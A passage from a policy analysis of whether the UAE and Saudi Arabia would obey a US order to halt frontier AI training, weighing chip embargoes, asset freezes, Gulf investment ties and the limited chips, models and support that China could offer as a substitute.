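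All three are aimed mainly at China, and none would cut off either Gulf state's supply. The Chip Security Act would affect the Gulf most directly, because it would also cover chips in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh. Its tracking would not show what the chips were computing, however, and the bill as Faisal describes it does not require remote shutdown, which is a separate technical tool. The MATCH Act could indirectly strengthen an American embargo by making it harder for China to produce substitutes.

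While Congress was negotiating, Nvidia announced on 12 November that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned, and said it expected its commitments to customers to continue without interruption. The company brought him back on 23 November while an investigation continued (Combs, 2026, *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). Between those dates, Mohammed Soliman told Hancock that the Gulf deals would probably survive Huang's departure because they are based on agreements between governments. Winter-Levy expected Nvidia to honour its contracts but to check more carefully how customers used the chips.

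Nvidia tightened its checks even with Huang back. On 30 November it said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). If Nvidia applies this to G42 and Humain, it would restore a little of the oversight that Washington gave up in July. But the software is meant to catch smuggling, and a host that decided to defy a halt order could probably disconnect it.

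### Would a ruler risk years of supply for a few weeks' work?

Even if an embargo takes effect slowly, someone who believes that dependence ensures obedience can still expect both rulers to comply. Both states' plans for AI after oil run for decades, so a ruler should care more about the next ten years of chip supply than about two more weeks of training.

A rough calculation supports this. If the 100 MW site rents out its chips for $3 an hour each, stopping for two weeks would cost about $35 million. If an embargo delayed a planned 1 GW site, with ten times as many chips, by a year, the host would lose about $9 billion in rent. The host wouldn't have to pay for the chips it didn't receive, so this calculation counts only a tenth of that, about $900 million, as a real loss. Refusing would still be the worse choice if it raised the chance of an embargo by more than about four percentage points.

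The threat to future shipments should be enough to make either state accept a short pause in ordinary commercial work. That threat is less reliable if the ruler thinks the training run is worth far more than rent, as Sheikh Tahnoun might if he expected it to produce artificial general intelligence. The Emirati government is more cautious in public. According to Just Security, its minister for AI has said the country is expanding in a measured way and not building "blindly" ahead of demand.

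The calculation also assumes that a Gulf state that obeyed would keep receiving chips. A ruler who has watched Washington repeatedly change its chip rules since May 2025 might expect them to change again whatever he does. He might also expect Washington to lift an embargo once the crisis had passed and American companies wanted their customers back.

The length of the halt matters most, because the threat to withhold future chips works only if the host expects to be allowed to use them. If Washington ordered an indefinite end to frontier training in the Gulf, chips for the next training cluster would lose most of their value to the host, and the threat to withhold them would put little pressure on it. If Washington ordered every AI data centre to close for good, an embargo would add almost nothing to the host's loss. To use chips as leverage, American officials would therefore have to say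 when and on what conditions work could resume.

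## Investment ties and the influence they give each side

The Gulf states keep hundreds of billions of dollars in the United States, and Washington could freeze that money within hours, long before a chip embargo would hurt them. But Gulf money also helps fund American data centres and AI companies, which gives Gulf rulers some influence over the government that would issue a halt order.

### Pledges and holdings

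The UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years (White House, 2025), an average of $140 billion a year. Holland and Maccioni, in *UAE commits to $1.4 trillion US investment, White House says*, reported that officials did not explain how the UAE would reach that total. The seven largest Gulf state funds, including those of Qatar and Kuwait, invested a record $70 billion in the United States in 2025, according to Martin (2026) in *Gulf sovereign funds ramp up US bets*. That figure excludes MGX and private Emirati companies. The UAE Embassy says the country is significantly ahead of its first-year targets, but those targets may be far below $140 billion.

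Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion in May 2025 and, according to the White House, raised this to almost $1 trillion in November. CSIS's *Saudi Arabia’s Mohammed bin Salman Got a Lot from Trump* noted that the crown prince's words were vaguer, and that creating "investment opportunities" need not mean investing in America. Callen (2025), in *The Saudi Trade and Investment Commitment to the United States in Perspective*, calculated that $1 trillion is 80 percent of the kingdom's annual output and about two-thirds of its foreign assets. An expert quoted by Jewish Insider (2026) said the Saudis announced nearly half a trillion dollars of deals in Trump's first term and completed only a fraction of them.

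In April 2026 the governor of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund said the fund would cut foreign investments from 30 to 20 percent of its total, according to Patterson's *Disappearing Gulf Capital*. On assets of $925 billion, that would leave $185 billion for investments outside Saudi Arabia, less than a fifth of the sum promised to the United States.

Gulf money already invested in the United States is easier to measure. The US Treasury surveys foreign holdings of American shares and bonds every year, and Arab News' *Saudi and UAE holdings of US Treasuries fall in September* (2026) gives the latest monthly figures, but only for government debt.

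| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Promised investment | $1.4 trillion over ten years | Almost $1 trillion, period unclear |
| American shares and bonds, June 2025 | $333 billion | $361 billion |
| US government debt, September 2026 | $108 billion | $136 billion |

These figures probably understate Gulf holdings. Shares that an Abu Dhabi fund keeps with a bank in London or Luxembourg may be counted under the bank's country, as the US Treasury's *Foreign Portfolio Holdings of U.S. Securities as of June 30, 2025* explains. The survey also leaves out companies and buildings that Gulf investors control directly. This may explain some of the gap between the $333 billion and the more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment that the Commerce Department cited in July 2026.

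The US government can freeze only Gulf money that is already invested in the United States. It cannot seize money that Gulf states have pledged but not yet invested, and those states gain some leverage because they can withhold it.

### How a freeze would work

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, and then block the property of a foreign government, company or person. The owner keeps legal title but can't sell or move the assets or collect income from them. The president needs no prior approval from Congress or a court, and banks have to obey as soon as the order takes effect. A dangerous training run in Abu Dhabi could plausibly count as such a threat.

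A freeze also fits Schelling's point that a threat needs an assurance, because frozen money can be returned. President Carter froze about $12 billion of Iranian assets in November 1979, ten days after Iranians seized the US embassy in Tehran. The United States released much of the money in exchange for the hostages in January 1981, so the method worked, but it took 14 months.

Washington can also block dollar payments. When a company in Dubai pays a Korean supplier in dollars, the money usually passes between accounts at banks in New York. This is called dollar clearing, and it lets American law apply to a payment between two foreigners. If the US barred its banks from handling Emirati payments, ordinary trade, including some of the oil trade, would start to fail the same day.

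The currency pegs are a further weakness. The UAE has fixed its dirham at about 3.67 to the dollar since 1997, and Saudi Arabia its riyal at 3.75 since 1986. To keep these rates, each central bank has to sell dollars at the fixed price to anyone who wants them. This is one reason Gulf central banks hold so much US government debt, according to TRENDS MENA. If a central bank lost access to its dollars, people would rush to exchange their dirhams or riyals before the peg broke. The peg could break within days, and imported food would then cost more.

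Saudi Arabia has large reserves to draw on. Its central bank held $497 billion in March 2026, according to Semafor. The US Treasury's *Major Foreign Holders of Treasury Securities* recorded $152 billion of US government debt for the whole kingdom that month, so most of the reserves were in other assets. Some of those assets would be out of Washington's direct reach, though a European bank that needs access to the US financial system might hesitate to help the Saudis use them.

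### The freezing of Russia's reserves in 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on Thursday 24 February 2022. On Saturday, the United States and its allies announced they would cut off Russia's central bank, and on Monday, before American markets opened, the US Treasury banned Americans from dealing with it. Russia lost the use of roughly $300 billion, about half its reserves. The rouble plunged that Monday, and the central bank more than doubled its interest rate to 20 percent.

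The freeze hurt Russia within one working day, but Russia kept fighting. By May the rouble was stronger than before the invasion, because Moscow had restricted moving money abroad and was still selling oil and gas, which the sanctions largely exempted. The Gulf states could not count on oil and gas income in the same way in late 2026, because war was disrupting their exports through the Strait of Hormuz.

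Russia had also prepared by selling most of its US government debt in 2018, and by 2022 only an estimated $5 billion of the frozen money was in the United States. Most was in Europe, so Washington needed European help. The UAE and Saudi Arabia keep far more of their assets where the US government could freeze them without help. The US would also be asking much less of them than it asked of Russia, because stopping a training run is a smaller concession than losing a war.

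Gulf investors did not abandon the dollar afterwards. Saudi holdings of US government debt fell to a six-year low of $108 billion in June 2023, but an economist quoted in Arab News' *The ebb and flow of Saudi Arabia’s US Treasury strategy* linked the fall to a large transfer to the Public Investment Fund. Saudi holdings were back at $140 billion a year later, when the UAE held $65 billion, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia’s US Treasury bond holdings rise to $140.3bn in June*. The UAE's holdings have since risen by two-thirds.

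Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that Saudi Arabia had privately hinted it might sell European bonds if the G7 confiscated Russia's frozen assets outright. The Saudi finance ministry denied making any threat. The G7 chose instead to lend Ukraine money against the income from the assets, but outsiders can't tell how much the Saudi hint influenced that decision.

Gulf states stay in dollars partly because they have almost nowhere else to put their money. Karen Young of Columbia University told AGBI (2025) that gold was the only real alternative to US government debt. The other possible reason is that Gulf rulers think a freeze could never happen to them. If so, the threat would be weak at first, and Washington might lose valuable days convincing them it was serious.

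### What a freeze would cost Washington

A freeze would do little direct damage to the American bond market. The two states own $244 billion of the $9.24 trillion of US government debt in foreign hands, or 2.6 percent, and a freeze would stop them from selling it. The bigger risk is how other owners would react. Most rich democracies joined in punishing Russia after it invaded a neighbour. But if Washington froze a partner's savings over a data centre, Japan, which has more than $1 trillion in US government debt, might start to doubt that its own holdings were safe.

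The threat of a freeze can still work when a freeze is unlikely, because the sums are so large. Suppose a freeze of the UAE's $333 billion lasted a year and cost its owners 5 percent of the value, or about $17 billion. By the rental estimate used earlier, stopping a 100 MW site for two weeks costs about $35 million. Refusing to stop would therefore be the worse choice if it raised the chance of a freeze by just one in 500. For a 1 GW site, the chance would have to rise by one in 50. This is better evidence for the argument from dependence than anything in the chip trade, but the threat works only on a ruler who thinks a freeze is possible and who values the training run at roughly what the computing would cost to rent.

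Washington could also freeze only the assets of G42, the company that had to stop. That would spare the central bank and frighten fewer bondholders. American firms could no longer pay G42, so OpenAI would probably have to leave Stargate UAE. This would hurt an American developer too, but in a crisis Washington may want OpenAI to leave anyway.

The US can also offer dollars as a reward. Patterson mentioned reports that the US Treasury and some Gulf governments were discussing emergency dollars in case the war kept blocking oil shipments. Such an offer might persuade a government short of cash to accept a halt, and it would not alarm anyone in Tokyo.

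### Gulf stakes in American AI companies

The Emirati investor MGX owns part of three leading American AI developers. Its stake in Anthropic showed an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on 19 November 2026, according to *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026). MGX also co-led a $122 billion funding round for OpenAI and joined a $20 billion round for xAI. The Qatar Investment Authority has backed Anthropic and xAI, and the Saudi company Humain put $3 billion into xAI before xAI merged with SpaceX, according to Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026). The known Saudi stake is therefore small compared with the Emirati ones.

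None of these investors is known to control a developer, so their influence comes mainly from the money they might invest next. In October 2026 OpenAI was in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and the American asset manager BlackRock about raising another $30 billion, according to *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026). A company in such talks has a reason to ask Washington to treat Abu Dhabi leniently.

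Patterson argued that no equally large source of capital is available to replace the Gulf's, and that without Gulf money American technology companies might have to borrow more, which investors dislike. She is probably right about developers that depend on huge funding rounds, but the danger looks smaller for the industry as a whole. The seven funds put $70 billion into the United States in 2025, but $29 billion of that went on Electronic Arts, a video game maker. The biggest American technology companies spend hundreds of billions a year on data centres.

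The Gulf states came close to using this influence early in the Iran war. In March 2026 an unnamed Gulf official told the Financial Times that several governments were reviewing their investment commitments and checking whether they could invoke force majeure, a contract clause that excuses a party when events make performance impossible (Dawn, *Gulf countries reviewing US investments amid Iran war*, 2026). The official called the review a precaution against tight budgets, but a government adviser said the White House had noticed it, according to Dunya News. The Daily Star's *Gulf states can make a financial point to Trump* argued that they should let Washington feel their displeasure. The war went on, and MGX bought more Anthropic shares when the company went public in November. If the review was a threat, the Gulf states did not carry it out against the AI companies, where doing so would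 have meant giving up good investments.

The stakes also reduce what the UAE would lose if Washington halted frontier training only in the Gulf. The work would probably move to American sites, and MGX would still profit as a part-owner of the developers. In the compliance test, this lowers what the host gains by continuing. A worldwide halt would remove that benefit, because the shares would fall too.

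### The promise to build in America

The UAE has promised to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and as powerful as those it builds at home, according to Al Majalla's *The AI alliance rewriting Washington’s Gulf strategy*. Fully matching the Abu Dhabi campus would require another 5 GW of capacity in the United States. MGX and its partners have already bought Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, for $40 billion and committed $5 billion more to expand it.

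This promise gives the UAE influence through the sites it hasn't yet paid for, much as a backlog of undelivered chips gives the US influence. Builders, utilities and governors are waiting for that money. The UAE can't remove a finished data centre from Texas, and Washington could freeze MGX's share of it. Stopping payments would take months to hurt, so threatening to do so could hardly reverse a halt order with a one-day deadline, though it could matter a good deal while officials were still deciding whether to send one.

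### The Trump family's crypto venture

Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls G42, also has a reported business tie to President Trump's family. His representatives paid $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company led by the families of Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff, shortly before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Phenomenal World cites a Wall Street Journal investigation published a year later. The chip deals, the licences and the export upgrade all came after the purchase.

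Any influence the purchase had on those decisions can only be inferred. Just Security said only that the tie "may also have helped" with the upgrade. The White House has repeatedly denied that Trump has conflicts of interest. The other evidence is mixed. Humain received the same first allowance as G42 without any reported stake in World Liberty, and G42 waited a long time for its licence despite the stake. But only the UAE got the upgrade, and officials gave other reasons for it.

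The tie could affect a halt order even if it bought no favors. An official proposing to freeze G42's assets would know that Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls the company, was in business with the president's family, and might hesitate or ask for stronger evidence. The same connection might help Washington, since Sheikh Tahnoun could get a private promise from people close to Trump and might trust it more than a letter from the Commerce Department. That trust would last only as long as this presidency. Just Security expected scrutiny of the Emirati deals to intensify if Congress changed hands, as it will in January 2027.

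### Small allies and a large one

Robert Keohane's article *The Big Influence of Small Allies* (1971) explained how weak states steered the United States during the Cold War. He compared America to an elephant yoked to a team of smaller animals that often led it. The small allies bargained with the State Department, but also worked through American agencies that needed something from them, such as armed forces that used their bases, and through sympathetic companies and members of Congress. Like Hirschman, Keohane saw that the weaker side could devote more of its attention to the relationship. American leaders were also less able to threaten an ally the more firmly they believed they needed it.

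The UAE fits this account well. The US military needs Al Dhafra air base, OpenAI wants capital and a finished campus, and the White House wants to announce investments. Each has a reason to argue in Washington for a narrower order, a later deadline or an exemption for G42. Saudi Arabia has fewer such allies in AI, though its Public Investment Fund has put $2 billion into the investment firm of Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law.

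One objection is that governments would override commercial interests in a grave crisis. Western companies had large investments in Russia in February 2022, and their governments froze Russia's reserves anyway. In June 2026 Washington ordered foreigners cut off from Anthropic's models three days after their release, although Anthropic was a leading American company and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala had bought a stake in it in 2024.

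This reply is convincing when everyone can see the danger. An invasion is hard to dispute, but the first evidence of a dangerous AI system may be a few test results that experts interpret differently, like those Anthropic and the government argued over. Officials would then have to decide whether the crisis was grave, and people with money in the Gulf would be among those advising them. Mutual dependence therefore probably does more to delay or weaken an order than to make a host defy it. A week of argument in Washington would give a training run as much extra time as a week's delay in Abu Dhabi, and if G42 won an exemption, the run could continue without the UAE violating the order.

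## Ties with China and how much of an alternative they offer

If the United States withdrew its missiles, chips or dollars, a Gulf ruler would probably turn to China. Both states already have close ties with China, and American officials have complained about some of those ties for almost forty years. The ties weaken a US halt order only to the extent that China could make up for the loss soon enough to matter.

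### What counts as hedging

Hedging means keeping working ties with rival powers so as not to depend wholly on one. In *The Essence of Hedging* (2008), Cheng-Chwee Kuik used the idea to explain how Malaysia and Singapore dealt with a rising China. He saw hedging as insurance for smaller states that can't predict what the great powers will do. But the main protector may trust a hedging state less and offer it less.

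Switching sides is rarer and takes much longer. Egypt expelled thousands of Soviet military advisers in the 1970s and turned to the United States, but its air force was still flying Soviet aircraft a decade later. China buys more Saudi oil than any other country does, but this trade doesn't oblige it to help Saudi Arabia in a crisis. The oil trade becomes a hedge only if it gives Saudi Arabia something to fall back on, such as a way to earn money outside the dollar system.

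In the compliance test, a hedge reduces L, the host's dependence on the United States. The baseline host had an L of 100, faced leverage of 40 and stood to gain 20 by continuing. China would have to make up for half of what the host stood to lose, cutting L to 50, before the host had no reason to obey.

### The secret missile purchase

In the 1980s Washington, under pressure from Congress, turned down some of Saudi Arabia's requests for missiles and more fighter aircraft. The kingdom then secretly bought several dozen DF-3 ballistic missiles from China, which it did not yet recognise. The missiles had a range of about 2,500 km, enough to reach Tehran or Tel Aviv. The Washington Post revealed the purchase in March 1988.

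The American ambassador, Hume Horan, delivered a protest, and King Fahd had him replaced within weeks. Saudi Arabia kept the missiles and refused to let Americans inspect them, though it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that year to calm fears that it wanted nuclear warheads. Despite this defiance, the United States still protected the kingdom, sending hundreds of thousands of troops to defend it after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990.

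A Saudi king therefore resisted Washington on a serious military matter and kept both the weapons and US protection, which counts against the claim that dependence ensures obedience. But the missiles were a poor substitute for that protection. They were too inaccurate to hit a target much smaller than a city, and they could not stop an invading army. When Iraqi troops reached the Saudi border, the king asked Washington for help.

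### Huawei, Khalifa port and the F-35

Gulf telephone companies bought equipment from Huawei, China's largest maker of network gear, because it was good and cheap. By 2019 the main operators in both countries had chosen it for parts of their 5G mobile networks. American officials warned that Beijing could use the equipment to spy, and they have pressed Riyadh about it ever since. The Saudi operator STC still has Huawei equipment in its network, according to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*.

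In January 2021, in the last hours of Trump's first term, the UAE signed an agreement to buy 50 F-35s, America's most advanced export fighter, as part of a $23 billion package that included drones and munitions. The Biden administration feared that Chinese equipment near the jets could collect data on them, and it wanted the UAE to remove Huawei from its networks before the jets arrived.

That spring, American intelligence agencies also concluded that China was secretly building a military facility at Khalifa port, near Abu Dhabi, where the Chinese shipping company COSCO runs a container terminal. American officials protested. In December 2021, Anwar Gargash, an adviser to the UAE's president, confirmed that his government had stopped construction because of American concerns, although it did not agree that the site was military.

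In the same month the UAE suspended the F-35 talks, citing the cost, technical requirements and American limits on how it could use the aircraft. It also ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France. The Emiratis had given way over the port, where they lost little by stopping work on a half-finished building. They had not given way over Huawei, because replacing a working telephone network would have been expensive and slow.

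The F-35 case gives some reason to doubt that threatening future chip shipments would work. The UAE kept the Huawei equipment it already had rather than give it up for aircraft it didn't yet have. But price and sovereignty also influenced that decision, so the case doesn't show how the UAE would act in a dispute over AI alone. France could also supply a good substitute for the fighter, while no one can supply one for a large order of Nvidia chips.

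In April 2023 The Washington Post reported, from leaked American intelligence documents, that construction at the port site had resumed about a year after the UAE said it had stopped. If the documents were right, the UAE complied only until American attention moved elsewhere. American agencies noticed because satellites can photograph a building site, but satellite photographs would not reveal that a training run had restarted inside a finished data centre.

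### How complete was G42's break?

G42 once used Huawei equipment and held shares in Chinese companies, including ByteDance, TikTok's creator. In late 2023, after months of American pressure, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Early in 2024 he said it had also sold its Chinese investments. That April, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 that gave it a minority stake and a board seat. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* reports that the companies gave the American and Emirati governments security assurances as part of the deal.

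The best precedent for Emirati obedience in AI is that G42, a company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, gave up a major supplier under American pressure. But G42 got money, better chips and access to OpenAI's models in return, and it had months to make the change. Washington would probably have to bargain hard to offer anything similar for a halt, and it might have only a day.

How much the UAE gave up is also in doubt. Press reports said that G42's Chinese holdings went to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm overseen by Sheikh Tahnoun. If so, Tahnoun, who also controls G42, kept much of his influence over them. He could respond to a halt order in the same way, by moving a training run from G42 to a sister company that the order did not name. American officials could prevent this by addressing the order to the UAE government and covering every site in the country.

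The break applied to G42 but not to the Emirati telephone operators, and it left Chinese software available. In 2025 the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi and G42 built K2 Think, a model for multi-step reasoning, on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* found no evident contractual barrier to this. American conditions had covered who supplied the machines but barely addressed whose models ran on them.

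### Saudi Arabia made no such break

Riyadh has kept its American and Chinese technology largely in separate organisations. Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025) reports that Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, guaranteed to American officials that the company would not buy Huawei equipment, and said of buying it, "I will never do that". Three weeks later Humain got its first large chip allowance.

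His promise covers only Humain. A few months before he made it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025), Huawei had been trying to sell AI chips to the Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government agency, and one person familiar with the talks called them advanced. Huawei also opened a cloud computing region in Riyadh in 2023. According to the same Bloomberg report, a Saudi state-backed AI fund had offered to divest from China if the United States asked, so at least some Saudi officials treat their Chinese ties as something they could trade away.

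Washington has so far tolerated Saudi Arabia's ties with China. In November 2025, President Trump agreed to sell the kingdom F-35s even though Huawei equipment was still in its telephone networks. The UAE had failed to get the same aircraft four years earlier, partly because of Huawei. Saudi officials might conclude that the US now penalizes hedging less, at least for a country as important as theirs.

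In a dispute over a halt, Saudi Arabia could turn to China more easily than the UAE could, because Chinese engineers and a Chinese cloud are already there. The UAE would have to invite back suppliers that G42 dismissed. But the UAE is likely to have a frontier-scale cluster first, so it would have more to protect by turning to China.

### How many chips China could spare

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's output from the memory and other parts the company can obtain, and compared it with Nvidia's. The last row converts each company's chips into the equivalent number of Nvidia's older H100s.

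| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, or at most 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges. The newest Ascend does roughly half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips are a version made for one stage of running models, and its slower memory makes it a poor choice for training.

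The 35,000 chips that Washington licensed for G42 in November 2025 have the computing power of about 126,000 H100s, by the ratio Epoch AI used for Stargate UAE. To match them, Huawei would have to send about 215,000 of its average chips, a seventh of its 2026 output. Filling the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi would take Huawei's entire output for seven years.

Chinese customers already want more chips than Huawei can make, so any that Beijing sent to Abu Dhabi would be chips that Chinese developers had hoped to get. Huawei's Ascend 910C was sold out in China by August (Liang, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, 2026). In September the company admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). It expected $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, based on orders it had already received (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei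 could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*, 2026).

Huawei's export offers in 2025 were correspondingly small. That July, according to Bloomberg, it was offering customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand a few thousand of its older 910B chips. It kept the better 910C chips in China but offered remote access to CloudMatrix 384, a system there that links 384 of them. The offers had led to no sales, and the Emiratis had shown no interest.

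Past forecasts of Chinese chip production have been too low, which is a reason for some caution. In 2025 a senior American official said Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips that year, but Epoch AI later estimated that it made about 800,000. The Council on Foreign Relations had called 800,000 a very aggressive assumption, and calculated that even with that many chips Huawei would have only about 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power, because Nvidia was growing too and its chips were better. At that level of output, a Gulf customer would still have found very few Huawei chips to buy.

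Forecasters disagree about when China will have many chips to export. Analysts at Bernstein expect its domestic chip capacity to exceed its total demand by 2028, according to the news site Forkast, which would leave chips for export. Epoch AI is more pessimistic because Huawei has relied on a stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI projects that the stockpile will run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's output through 2028. China could also have a surplus without much progress if Chinese companies find Huawei's chips unattractive and buy fewer than expected. Either way, a ruler who receives a halt order in 2027 can't count on a large delivery of Chinese chips.

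Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's best Ascend chip of 2026 and $40,000 for a comparable Nvidia chip. The Nvidia chip does more than three times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two move about the same amount of data per dollar, and data movement often limits a chatbot's speed. A Gulf government that lost its American chips could therefore keep some public services running on Huawei's at a reasonable cost, though it could not train a frontier model on them.

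Buying Huawei chips could bring American penalties. The Commerce Department asserts control over the newer Ascend chips because Huawei uses American technology to produce them. In 2025 it withdrew a warning that covered their use "anywhere in the world", but kept guidance that using them without approval could bring penalties. The risk of penalties should deter Humain while it still hopes for Nvidia chips, but would hardly deter a state already under a full American embargo.

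### Models from China and France

Gulf states could replace American models with Chinese ones far more easily than they could replace American chips. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable machines can download a copy and run it without permission. If Washington cut off Claude or ChatGPT, a Saudi ministry could switch to Qwen or another open-weight Chinese model within days, with some loss of quality. Neither Beijing nor Washington could later switch off the ministry's copy.

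A government that used a Chinese model for long, adapting it to its own data and building it into public services, would have to retrain a replacement if it wanted to switch. It would also have to explain to Washington why it had chosen the Chinese model. The university behind K2 Think has since reduced these risks by basing the next version on a model it trained itself.

Gulf states can also hedge by working with France, which irritates Washington less than working with China. The UAE has committed between $35 billion and $59 billion to data centres in France, and MGX owns part of Mistral, according to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*. Mistral also publishes the weights of some of its models, so Emirati companies could run those models in the UAE.

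The French option is weakest in hardware, since Mistral trains on Nvidia chips. If a French site took over a training run that Washington had ordered stopped in Abu Dhabi, Washington could threaten the site's chip shipments, and Paris might well agree that the run was dangerous. But for an Emirati official who wants work to continue outside American control after a long halt, a partly Emirati-funded campus near Paris is more useful than a promise of Huawei chips.

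### What each tie could replace

No Gulf state has tried to replace American support on this scale, so the timings in the table are estimates.

| What Washington might withdraw | Best substitute from China or France | When it could help |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | Open-weight models such as Qwen, or Mistral's | Hours to days |
| Nvidia's engineers | Chinese technicians with experience of Nvidia chips | Days to weeks |
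| Cloud computing | Rented capacity in China | Days to weeks, in small amounts |
| New AI chips | Huawei's Ascend chips | Months for a few thousand, years for a large cluster |
| Dollars | Oil sales in yuan and loans from China's central bank | Weeks, for a small part of the loss |
| Fighter aircraft | French Rafales or Chinese models | Years |
| Missile warnings and interceptors | Chinese radars and air-defence missiles | Years for a full system |

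The substitutes that could arrive quickly would help a host keep a data centre working, but nearly everything that keeps its cities safe would take longer to replace. China makes air-defence missiles, but they would not fit the American launchers that Gulf crews have trained on. It has no network of bases in the Gulf comparable to America's and has not promised to defend either state. Saudi Arabia's pact with Pakistan, which buys most of its weapons from China, could bring in some Chinese equipment indirectly, but only gradually.

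China's influence over Iran did not protect Saudi Arabia from Iranian attack in the 2026 war, even though China had brokered an agreement in March 2023 in which the two countries restored diplomatic relations. Iran did, however, attack Saudi Arabia less fiercely than it attacked the UAE.

China could not do much about frozen dollars either. In November 2023 its central bank agreed to a currency swap that let Saudi Arabia's central bank draw up to 50 billion yuan, then about $7 billion. That is less than 2 percent of the kingdom's reserves in March 2026. The UAE's swap, renewed the same month as the Saudi deal, was smaller. Selling more oil in yuan would help more over time, but the yuan would be most useful for buying Chinese goods.

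### The declaration and the summit of November 2026

On 15 November 2026 the UAE and Qatar joined the United States and seven other countries in signing the San Francisco Declaration, a statement on protecting the supply chains for advanced AI. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on chips, minerals and energy that began in December 2025, as Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) reported. Saudi Arabia did not sign, and in June The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) did not name it among the members.

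The signatories of the San Francisco Declaration agreed to identify sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, protect them from theft and hostile control, and enforce their own protective laws more strongly. They also proposed five working groups, including one on security and resilience, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). None of the reported commitments is about stopping AI work by their own companies. The text also mentions the need to address economic coercion. The drafters surely had China in mind, but an Emirati diplomat could cite the phrase against a US chip embargo.

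Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, noted criticism that the initiative is non-binding and unfocused, but still thought it the best-placed grouping of its kind. The UAE's signature is hardly a promise to obey a halt order, but it is a better sign that the country is aligning with the US, because signing lost it some goodwill in Beijing. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of forming "an exclusive small circle". The signatories could also use a working group on security to agree on halt procedures before a crisis, if the US proposed them.

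Four days later Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen for the first three-way talks between the leaders of their countries. They agreed to pursue United Nations reform, increase oil supplies and work to reduce nuclear risks, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). Their declaration did not mention the war with Iran. Trump said he and Xi agreed that Iran must fully reopen the Strait of Hormuz, but Kurtenbach, Leung and Madhani (2026), in *Takeaways from the historic summit between Trump, Xi and Putin*, saw no sign that he had secured Chinese or Russian help. The meeting also produced no new agreement on advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

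This did little to change Gulf rulers' choice between the two powers. China showed no new willingness to restrain Iran on their behalf, so it remained a poor source of protection. But the United States and China did not agree on common AI rules, so a host state that defied Washington could still hope that Beijing would listen.

### What Beijing could offer in mid-crisis

If Washington ordered Stargate UAE to stop, OpenAI withdrew its model and engineers, and G42 kept control of the chips, Beijing could respond within days. It could send technicians, help G42 run or train Chinese models on the site, and rent it some computing capacity in China, much as Huawei proposed in 2025. It could also promise Ascend chips later, agree to pay for more oil in yuan, and veto any American resolution at the UN Security Council.

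Technicians might be the most valuable help China could offer. Chinese companies have kept Nvidia chips working for years without full support from the manufacturer, because American rules bar them from buying the best ones. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen repaired banned Nvidia chips, and that one of them could handle up to 500 a month. By the worst-case estimate given earlier, a site with 35,000 chips would lose about 270 a month. The newest Nvidia systems are harder to repair than the older chips those firms knew, but such help could probably keep a cut-off site running longer than the US government would want.

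China would want something in return, perhaps access to the American chips or a copy of any model left on the site. Agreeing to that would be dangerous for the host, because the US would be much less likely to forgive the UAE for letting Chinese engineers into a data center with Blackwell chips than for delaying a halt, which it might overlook once the crisis had passed.

In the compliance test, suppose Chinese help reduces the baseline host's possible loss from 100 to 90. If nothing else changes, American leverage falls from 40 to 36. But if accepting the help also raises the chance of losing American support after defiance from 0.5 to 0.7, leverage rises to 54, because the smaller loss is now more likely. Accepting would therefore make sense mainly for a ruler who had already decided to defy Washington, or who thought he had lost American support anyway. For him, Chinese technicians would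 also raise V, the gain from continuing, by making the site more valuable.

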